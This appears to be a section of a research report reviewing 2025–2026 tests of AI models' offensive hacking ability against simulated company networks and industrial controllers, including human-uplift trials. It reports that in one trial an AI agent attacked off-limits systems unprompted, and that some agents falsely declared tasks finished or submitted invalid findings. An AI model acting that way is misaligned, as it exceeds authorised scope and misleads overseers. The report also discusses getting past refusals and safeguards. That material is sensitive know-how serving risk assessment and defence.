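In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range it had designed to avoid both weaknesses of The Last Ones. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts, and the model has to gain administrator control of the research part.

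Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 finished |
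| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. Mythos Preview had a token limit higher than that on a much weaker network, and it failed seven times out of ten.

A model that succeeded three quarters of the time would succeed in twelve runs in a row only about 3% of the time, so twelve straight successes are unlikely to be luck. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less certain because it leaves out unfinished runs, some of which might have failed.

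This result settles several doubts about the earlier ranges. Nobody had guaranteed that a way in existed, so the models could not assume that every obstacle had a solution. The network was new, so no published walkthrough could have been in the training data. Besides running familiar tools in the right order, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The gap between 3 in 10 and 12 in 12 also makes it hard to argue that models are too erratic to carry out a long attack.

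It also qualifies a finding from a few months before, when Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Both results can be right, because Irregular's hardest challenges concern particular pieces of software and hardware, whereas a network has many systems and connections for an attacker to examine, and one weak combination may be enough.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the many conditions AISI attached to its results. The most important is that there was no security team and no human or AI response to alerts, although automatic protection ran on the machines. Even the faster model took a median of 15 hours, which would have given a team at a real company most of a day to notice something and cut off access. The Zero Energy test can't show whether the team would have noticed. GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol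 in Irregular's tests of evasion, which suggests that stealth has improved less than the ability to break in.

A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test is therefore good evidence about moving through a hardened network but weaker evidence about getting into one. Many real attackers also skip the break-in by starting with a stolen password, but having to break in would have slowed the models or made some runs fail.

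The attack was made easier because AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work properly in the simulation, and because the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other differences could make a real company either easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own machines, while most organisations now use cloud services for things like logins. It has no employees, who might report something odd but might also be tricked. It also has none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company and often give attackers an easier way in. An average company may well be less secure than Zero Energy, though a well-run one with staff watching the network around the clock may be more secure.

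AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do without those restrictions, which may be more than a member of the public could get them to do. This is the right condition for testing what a state that builds its own models, or a thief who has copied one, could do. For an ordinary criminal with a paid account, the results are closer to an upper limit, though AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human directing the model could all raise performance.

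Zorz also reports that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In this network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded when working alone, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. Without safeguards, the newer model would therefore have made nearly the largest possible difference there to someone who could supply only a goal and a few hundred dollars. An expert team might have got in anyway, and AISI published no human result for Zero Energy, so how much faster or cheaper the model would make such a team is unknown. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the two models.

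### An earlier test on a live network

Simulations leave out the disorder of a real organisation's network, and few researchers have been allowed to test AI agents on one. In 2025, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan tested several on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's consent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agents and ten security professionals each looked for flaws. The team had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, a harness in which one model supervises others and a separate component checks their findings before submission.

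The two numbers people often quote from this study, 9 vulnerabilities found by the AI and 49 by the humans, measure different things. The 9 are the valid findings of one ARTEMIS configuration in ten hours, and the 49 are all the different flaws found by ten professionals combined. Each professional had between 3 and 13 valid findings, with a median of 6.5. The agent had more valid findings than eight of the ten professionals. A fair comparison with the whole group would have required ten separate agent runs with the duplicates removed, which the researchers did not attempt.

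The same configuration came second overall, behind one of the professionals, on the study's score, which rewards severe and technically difficult findings. It cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The ranking often appears alongside a lower figure of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of the other ARTEMIS configuration, which had 6 valid findings and came seventh out of the 15 people and agents ranked.

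Lin and colleagues also found that CTF scores can miss how much an agent's harness matters on a real network. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside a simpler harness, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 in ARTEMIS outperformed half the professionals, while GPT-5 in the simpler harness came last. The simpler agents tended to declare themselves finished early, some in under 20 minutes, which a short challenge doesn't penalise.

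Nearly a fifth of the submissions from the better ARTEMIS configuration were invalid, as were almost half of those from the other, while most of the professionals made no false reports. ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, and it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had overlooked, it found each of them at least once. Its misses therefore came more from not knowing where to look than from a lack of technical skill, and a knowledgeable person could give it that direction.

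The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which helped the attackers. The ten-hour limit made the task harder, since such work usually takes one to two weeks. The task was also to list flaws, whereas an intruder needs to reach a particular goal and may need only one flaw to do so. The samples were too small for statistical tests, and every model in the study is now several generations old. No comparable trial of late-2026 models on a live network has replaced the study, so the strongest results for current models come from simulated companies, and the best comparison with professionals on a real network involves much weaker models.

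## Tests on industrial equipment and simulated plants

An attacker who has taken over a company's office network still has to reach the machines that run its pumps, valves or circuit breakers, understand them and make them do something harmful. Most public tests of whether AI models can do this date from 2026. They tend to examine one part of the attack and give the model a head start on the rest.

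### From the office network to the plant

AISI's Cooling Tower range covers more of an attack than most tests do. It places a simulated plant behind office machines, and a complete attack takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the newest models, from early 2026, averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and that no run completed more than three. This was still an improvement, since no earlier model had reliably completed any of the steps.

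A single pass rate for the whole range doesn't show where a model fails, as Mythos Preview did among the office machines in AISI's April result. Suppose one model gets through the office machines in 10% of runs and through the plant in 90% of the runs that reach it, while another model has these rates reversed. Both finish 9% of the time, but an attacker who already had access to the plant's network would succeed nine times as often with the first.

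In May, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. A model working alone can therefore get from a simulated office into a simulated plant and complete an attack there. Its reliability is much less certain, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also describes Cooling Tower as small and undefended.

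The May result is the latest public result for Cooling Tower, although much stronger models have come out since. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the hardened Zero Energy network in every run, would probably get past Cooling Tower's office machines. But AISI's December results for that model come from a company network, so they don't show what it would do once it reached a plant.

In October, Booz Allen reported far more success in tests on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. The models navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved equipment within minutes. Starting from a compromised network perimeter, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

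The models moved real equipment in a laboratory, which is better evidence that they can control physical equipment than a simulation can give. But it doesn't show that they could damage a plant, where the same movement might be harmless or set off a safety system. The models also met every objective, so the scenarios were too easy to show the limit of what they can do.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours to get through Zero Energy, about 55 times as long as the 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory. The models in the laboratory are unlikely to have been 55 times better, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the networks and the goals. But if some real plants are as easy to reach as the one in the laboratory, a security team that needs an hour to react to an alert would be too late to keep the intruder out of the control network.

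### Making sense of industrial data

Industrial systems use file formats and network protocols that most programmers never see. The evidence suggests that these slow models down less than they slow people who are new to the field.

In October 2025, the industrial security company Dragos ran a 48-hour CTF with 34 challenges and more than 1,000 teams. Most tasks were things an investigator does after an attack, such as reading event logs, searching recorded network traffic and taking apart malicious programs. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security firm, entered its own AI system. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reached first place between hours 7 and 8 and finished sixth, with 32 challenges solved. The top three teams each solved 33.

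Sixth place understates the system's ability in one respect, because the company switched it off after 24 hours, halfway through the competition. At that point, before deductions for hints, it had as many points as the team that went on to win. But the result also overstates what the AI could do alone. The company took every available hint, and people fetched the challenges, submitted the flags, gave the system small hints of their own and sometimes brought in other companies' models.

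Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues calculate that the system reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. One of those five took more than 20 hours, which made the average much slower, and the fastest human team was about ten minutes behind the AI. This suggests that in 2025 an AI system with some human help could keep pace with the best human teams at analysing industrial evidence, though the competition didn't involve taking control of a working plant.

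*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) adds some live targets. Its 81 tasks concern digital substations, the sites where a power grid changes voltage and switches lines on and off. Thirty tasks use configuration files, thirty use recorded network traffic, and 21 require the model to interact with a simulated device over a network. The team, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, ran five models with and without specialised tools it had built for these systems. The averages below give each model equal weight.

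| Type of task | Average success without the tools | Average success with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 78% | 93% |
| Recorded traffic | 70% | 77% |
| Live simulated device | 41% | 79% |

Without the tools, the models were much better at reading about a substation than at acting on one. Keppler and colleagues found that the models could handle the field's vocabulary but lost track of the system's state over a long series of actions. The tools nearly doubled the models' success rate on live tasks. The rate for GPT-5.1, the best of the five, rose from 60% to 98%.

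Those last figures may be somewhat too high. GPT-5.1 solved 95% of all the tasks in the comparison of tools, but 86% in the main results, which were averaged over three runs. The researchers also write that the models did badly on the live tasks with the most serious consequences, which doesn't fit well with a score of 98% on live tasks as a whole.

More generally, a score that depends on special tools also reflects the knowledge their builders put into them, in this case knowledge of substations. The 79% is a reasonable estimate of what the model could do for an attacker who already has similar tools or can get a model to write them. For a beginner with only a chatbot, the 41% is probably closer, and even that assumes the person can connect the model to the device.

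### A plan on paper

The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had them write complete attack plans. This tested planning, which falls between knowing about attacks and carrying them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the results from October. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

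| Models | Success at complete plans |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, enough to rule out chance as the cause of gaps this large.

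It is still unclear why three models that Frenos counts among the most advanced did worse than a free one. They may have lacked the ability, refused some of the requests or worked badly with the fairly simple harness. Frenos did not name the models, so outside researchers can't check which explanation is right or compare the scores with the same models' results in other tests. That comparison would help to show whether models that plan well also hack well.

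Even a 90% success rate at planning is weaker evidence of danger than a lower success rate at carrying out attacks, because carrying out an attack tests the plan's assumptions. A plan can match everything in the description of a target and still fail at the site if the equipment has changed since the description was written, or if the process responds to a command differently than predicted.

Frenos also supplied the information about the target. A real attacker would have to collect that information, and any errors in it would carry over into the plan, even if the model reasoned well.

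A planning score isn't a strict upper limit, though, because a model gets feedback from the target only after it starts carrying out the plan, when it can notice an error and try something else. Frenos' co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better harness, with more context and feedback, could have improved the results. A model might fail to write a correct plan but still reach the goal by trial and error, at least where errors have no consequences.

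In a real plant, an attacker's errors can harm the victim as well as the attacker. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. In most hacking tests a failed attempt counts as harmless, but a hundred clumsy attempts on a real waterworks might do some damage even if none reached its goal.

### From a command to a physical effect

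*PLCBench* follows the physical side most closely of these tests. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues from Zhejiang University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and the University of Bristol published it in August 2026. They connected four real commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to simulated processes involving tanks and heating. The simulation supplied the sensor readings and responded to the controllers' commands as a simplified plant would.

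The researchers gave the model a network connection to the controller, the address, the type of process and the harmful state it was supposed to bring about. The model had to work out the details of the installation. It had one hour and 100 actions. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds. They judged this from their own record of the process, not from the model's report.

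Each of five models made three attempts at every combination of controller and process, which gives 48 runs per model and 240 in all.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

Overall, 75 runs succeeded, or 31%. GPT 5.5 accounted for more than half of them, so the average is a poor measure of both the best model and the others. Some of the low scores may also reflect caution, because refusals counted as failures.

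In 98 runs, the model never got any valid data from the controller. Almost all of these runs involved two of the four controllers, and only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever got valid data from either of those two. This supports the common view that the variety of industrial equipment gives it some protection. A test on a single type of controller could also mislead, because a tester who chose one of the other two would have seen hardly any difficulty with access.

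In 137 runs, the models changed a value that the process depended on. A conventional hacking test would probably have counted all of these runs as successes, but 62 of them (45%) did not produce the lasting physical effect. In some, the process barely reacted. In others, it briefly entered an abnormal state before the controller or an automatic protection brought it back to normal.

GPT 5.5 caused the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models did so in 37 of 97. A test that stopped once a command was accepted would therefore have overstated physical success by more than four fifths for the five models together, but only slightly for GPT 5.5. Physical control was an obstacle for most models in mid-2026, but the best one had already largely overcome it in these small processes, and stronger models have since been released.

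It is doubtful that this would carry over to a large plant. Even within the test, success depended heavily on how complex the process was. On the two easier controllers, the four weaker models succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with the simplest process but in only 3 of 24 with the most complex one, where several tank levels affect one another. A refinery or a power station has far more connected variables than that. The models also did better when they could see more of the process. Of the runs that had changed a relevant value, 64% reached the goal with the fuller view, compared with 44% without it. Knowledge of the particular plant seems to help a good deal, and CTF scores don't measure whether an attacker has it.

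Every problem in PLCBench had a solution, which may not be the case at a real site. Tests that use planted vulnerabilities share this weakness. The researchers included a combination of controller and process only after checking with their own script that the harmful state was reachable. Without this check, a broken set-up would have looked like a failure of the model.

Some of the rules made the test harder for the models. The researchers barred certain kinds of action, capped the models' traffic and gave them only an hour, which is short for an intrusion. GPT 5.5 had 28 successes after 50 actions and 38 after 100, so it was still adding successes when it reached the action limit, which a patient attacker would not face.

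Zhou and colleagues also define harm narrowly. Thirty seconds above a limit would be dangerous in some plants and trivial in others, and a simulated tank can't spill or burst. CritBench requires even less for success on its live tasks, where a model only has to change the state of a software device. A model that scored 98% on those tasks would still have had to get through the stage at which 45% of the comparable PLCBench runs failed.

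### What the experts contributed

None of these tests measured uplift, because the testers did not compare the same attacker with and without the model. Two other experiments come closer to that comparison, and they suggest different conclusions.

In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, used Claude to attack a simulated water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for the US cybersecurity agency. The purpose was defensive, as security teams re-enact known attacks to find gaps in their protection, then repeat them to check whether the repairs work. PNNL estimates that the AI cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

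If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour working weeks, the work went at least 27 times faster for people who were already experts. But the comparison is only the laboratory's estimate, and nobody timed a second team doing the same job without AI. The researchers had also built a harness with ready-made tools for the model. When one tool failed during a run, Claude recognised the failure and found another known way to do the same thing, which suggests it was doing more than following a script.

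PNNL's staff knew the plant, had permission to attack it and could start again whenever something went wrong. They were also re-enacting attacks, which takes less invention than devising new ones. An attacker would not have all these advantages. However, the staff used Claude Sonnet 4, and several generations of stronger models have come out since.

The security company Forescout reported the other experiment in September 2026. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to work on a similar one. They succeeded after eight hours and 32 minutes and $535.74 in model fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. They might have done just as well without Claude. When they tried to take the attack further, the AI left the controller permanently unusable.

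In this experiment, AI helped specialists break into an industrial controller, but they had already built a working attack for the first device. Forescout's Daniel dos Santos told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI did not do the job entirely on its own and needed a researcher's help to focus. The team repeatedly had to steer it away from false leads.

For people like these, the chance of success without the model may have been close to 1 already. If it was, the uplift in that chance was close to

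1 − 1 = 0

and the only remaining question is whether the model saved time. The answer depends on how long the same team would have needed by itself. With a figure of three days, the model would have helped a lot. With a figure of six hours, it would have slowed them down and cost $536 as well. Forescout measured only the time with AI, so the experiment cannot settle the matter.

The test also provides little evidence about how much AI would help beginners. They have the most room to improve because they can do almost none of the task alone, but they would have lacked the expert guidance that got the model past its dead ends. Measuring the AI's benefit to them would require repeating the task with beginners.

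Forescout concluded that the difficulty, cost and expertise involved would probably make this kind of attack "less attractive than easier alternatives" for now, as quoted in TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. TechRadar objects, correctly, that $500 is nothing to a state that wants to attack infrastructure, but the main obstacle in the experiment was the limited supply of specialists' attention. A state that employs such specialists can already do much of this work. AI might let it work on more devices at once, if each one took up less of an expert's time.

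The ruined controller is hard to classify. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden, or to control the process precisely, would have failed and probably given themselves away. One who only wanted to cause trouble might have been satisfied, because a plant can't run the process until someone replaces the controller.

The PNNL and Forescout results are compatible because the tasks differed. Both involved expert teams using Claude models, but PNNL's task was to repeat something known with suitable tools, while Forescout's required new technical work on an unfamiliar device. AI seems to have saved far more time on PNNL's kind of task. Forescout used the Claude models of early 2026, and based on range results since then, a current model would probably need less steering.

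### How close the tests come to a real plant

The tests differ most in what the AI received at the start and in what it acted on.

| Test | What the AI started with | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Access to the office network | Simulated office and plant |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | A compromised perimeter, for the 16-minute result | Physical equipment |
| Dragos CTF | Challenge files, hints and some human help | Files and recordings |
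| CritBench, live tasks | A connection to the device, with or without special tools | Simulated device |
| Frenos | Information about the target | Nothing, since the result was a plan |
| PLCBench | A connection to the controller and a stated goal | Real controllers, simulated processes |
| PNNL | Purpose-built tools and an attack to re-enact | Simulated water plant |
| Forescout | An existing attack and expert guidance | One real controller |

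The strongest results on separate stages of an attack do not together show that a model can complete the whole attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened company network every time, Booz Allen's models crossed into the control network in minutes, and GPT 5.5 caused the harmful state in 79% of its runs. But these are different models in different networks, and each later test started from a position that the one before it had not shown the model reaching. Multiplying the success rates would assume, for example, that the controller an attacker finally reaches is as accessible as the ones on the researchers' bench. Only a test that follows one model from the office network to the physical process can check this. Cooling Tower does so, with success in 3 of 10 runs, but its plant is simulated.

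These tests mostly leave out defenders. Cooling Tower has none, and PLCBench gave models an hour with a controller while nobody monitored the process. Researchers disagree about how much difference a security team would make. Paul Shaver, who heads industrial security at the firm Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. The traces that models left in *AgentCyberRange* suggest that defenders could detect them, though those tests took place on ordinary computer networks. Control networks may be easier to monitor because their traffic is so repetitive that an unusual command stands out, but many older devices do not log commands.

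The tests provide even less evidence about safety systems. PLCBench included some automatic protections, which account for part of the gap between causing a brief disturbance and causing a lasting one. But its results don't show how often attacks would succeed against a hazardous plant with an independent safety system and operators who can intervene manually. They are better evidence about the many small installations that have a single controller and little else.

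How much detail testers publish varies just as widely. Keppler and colleagues have released their code, so others can repeat the test on newer models. Zhou and colleagues plan to release only the parts they consider safe, along with a version that runs without physical controllers. Holding back the rest is sensible because a full account of a successful attack on industrial equipment could help attackers, but it means outsiders have to take more on trust. Frenos's decision to withhold the names of the models is harder to justify, since a name and a score would not help anyone attack a waterworks.

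Some industrial testing never becomes public. Dragos' chief executive, Robert M. Lee, draws on "non-public work with frontier AI labs" in a talk on industrial threats, according to Dragos' *frontier ai in ot defense*. AI companies and a few contractors may therefore know considerably more about the newest models than the published results show. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are more or less alarming.

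Many of the testers also have something to sell. Booz Allen, Frenos, Forescout and Dragos are all in the security business. In September, a month before the laboratory results, Booz Allen (2026) launched a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. Alias Robotics tested its own system, and Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* uses the result to promote that system as an essential tool for protecting infrastructure. Anthropic, which published the PNNL result, makes the model that produced it. These interests affect which experiments a company runs and which results it announces, though they don't make the figures wrong. Forescout's conclusion is more believable than most, since a security company has little to gain from telling customers that attackers have easier options.

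The university teams and AISI have no such products, and their results are less dramatic than Booz Allen's, partly because they tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Such results can quickly become outdated. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower only a month before the first completed run.

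## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

Forescout did not measure how its team would have done without Claude. A randomised trial provides that kind of comparison. Researchers recruit similar people, randomly assign them to work with the model or with only ordinary tools, and give everyone the same tasks and the same amount of time. Because access to the model is the only systematic difference between the two groups, the difference in their success rates is a direct estimate of uplift.

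A comparison without random assignment can mislead even when many people take part. In a 72-hour competition on the training platform Hack The Box, about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without them, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The groups are too large for luck to explain the 27-point gap. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can set up an AI agent may already be better hackers or more determined to finish.

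Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges fell to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, and that the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. AI may help weaker players most, but the same pattern would appear if fewer casual players, who tend to give up early, had entered with AI.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND, a US research institute, ran the largest randomised trial in hacking so far for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that together make up a complete attack. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours, and half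 could use AI. The AI group used the leading models of August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so they could easily have arisen by chance even if AI made no difference.

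Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and attributes it to some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. The skills would presumably help a real attacker too, but the motivation might not, because a criminal who expects a large payment may already be highly motivated.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The speed figures are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have dropped out, their times would have raised the AI group's average and made the time saved look smaller than it was.

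Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the help the public could get from these chatbots with their safeguards on. An attacker with an unrestricted model of the same quality might have got more help.

### How a trial can miss a real effect

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task without AI and 30% can with it, and a trial puts 25 people in each group. The true uplift is 20 points, but the observed figure will vary by chance from one trial to the next. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is

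√(0.1 × 0.9 / 25 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 25) = 0.11

By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 21.5 points. The true difference is slightly smaller than that, so a trial of this size has only about a 45% chance of finding a significant difference, even though the tool triples people's success. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 59 people per group.

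RAND's trial was bigger than this, but splitting the participants by skill level makes the groups smaller. If half of them were novices, each novice group had about 39 people. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 22 points, so an observed uplift of 18 points would be compatible with anything from no help to a 40-point gain. The trial is weak evidence that chatbots helped novices, but it can't rule out that they helped a lot.

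On the harder chains, so few people succeeded that even a moderately larger trial would hardly have been better at detecting a difference between the groups. In the invented example of an industrial attack at the start of this report, help with one stage raised a novice's chance of completing the attack from 0.01% to 0.18%. A trial would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Scoring each step separately, as RAND also did, provides more information from the same number of participants.

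Very small trials are common in biology, where researchers have studied uplift for longer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory pilot with five people per group as underpowered, meaning too small to detect an effect reliably. With groups that size, even three successes in one group and none in the other would not be statistically significant.

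### The same challenges, given to an agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a retest with a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them came to less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only a little, to get past processes that had hung.

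The main change was that the AI went from an adviser, which depends on its user's skill, to an agent that acts. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a live CTF, experts wrote effective prompts while novices' poor prompts led to failures. An agent runs the command, reads the error message and tries again without the user, so much of what novices lacked in the first study was no longer needed in the second.

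The retest does not measure uplift in the way the trial did, because it had no volunteers and no control group. RAND also used newer models, let them act for themselves, and had researchers supervise them, so comparing the two results can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act. That would take a trial in which some people used the old models and others the new ones, with both sets of models tested as chatbots and as agents.

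A rough estimate of uplift is still possible, since people without AI have probably not become much better at hacking since 2025. Nearly all of them failed the harder chains in the first trial, so their chance of success was close to zero. If a novice with Claude Code would succeed as reliably as the researchers did, the uplift on those challenges is close to

1 − 0 = 1

which is the largest value possible. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve them. That seems likely for most people, given how little the prompts required, but a researcher who knows that a challenge has a solution will keep the agent running when a beginner might give up. No one has yet tested this with beginners in a controlled trial. There is at least one real case of a beginner managing with an agent, since Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude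 and Codex*, reports on an unskilled attacker who breached 14 companies.

The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, so at least one run was easier than a fresh start. Almost anyone could have afforded the run even at several times the price, so this hardly affects the conclusion. A more serious limit is that the targets were passive. Sperisen and colleagues consider CTFs close to saturation and recommend adding active defenders, who might use AI as well.

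### People directing agents

A trial published in November 2026, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the comparison that RAND's retest left out. The researchers sorted 40 people into 20 pairs, matched mainly on their experience of penetration testing, in which a client pays for an authorised attack on its own systems. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the AI agent Claude Code. The researchers ran it on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because that model rarely refused such work. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network, and only the network's outer part could be reached from outside. The researchers also ran the agent on the same task once by itself.

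| | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

Of the participants with AI, 65% reached internal systems, compared with 15% of those without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. Each group had only 20 people, fewer than the 25 in the example, but the effect was so large that the margin of error still leaves a gain of at least about 24 points. RAND's technical participants had gained 5 points on the easiest chain with the chatbots of 2025. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the much larger gain here is consistent with agents helping more than advisers. The model fees were also low, at about 5% of what the participants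 earned, or roughly $7.50 per person.

All 40 people broke into the outer part of the network, so few can have been complete beginners. Someone working without AI got the highest score, 158, while the best score with the AI agent was 135.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents together got further than either could separately. Their explanation is plausible. In one session, the agent reported that it had exhausted its options, the participant told it to search more widely, and it then found a way into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. But the agent worked alone only once. Even with an even chance of getting in, it would fail half the time, so one failure is weak evidence that it needed a person.

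In biology, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models often did better alone than with a novice, although novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without it. A person can evidently make a good model perform worse as well as help a weaker one. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every run without human direction, so a human partner may already add much less to the strongest models than to DeepSeek's.

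The last row of the table shows that people with the agent made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people without AI, although four participants accounted for most of them. In some sessions, the agent started testing a forbidden network without being told to. On a network connected to a plant, such attempts could disturb equipment that the attacker never meant to touch.

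### No trials on industrial tasks

Neither RAND nor Yu's team used industrial equipment or a simulated plant. RAND's challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, and Yu's team used a network like a company's. No published trial seems to have compared people with and without AI on an industrial target.

AI developers have run most of their human trials on dangers other than hacking. Amazon's study for its Nova 2.0 Lite model involved nearly 800 people, but it dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, describes two uplift trials in biology.

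Much of the other work on how AI helps attackers has no comparison group, or no people at all. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single novice who used an AI agent on CTF tasks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) defines "help" as what an agent achieves by itself. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench partly to estimate how far an unskilled user could get with a model's help, but bases that estimate on the model's own performance.

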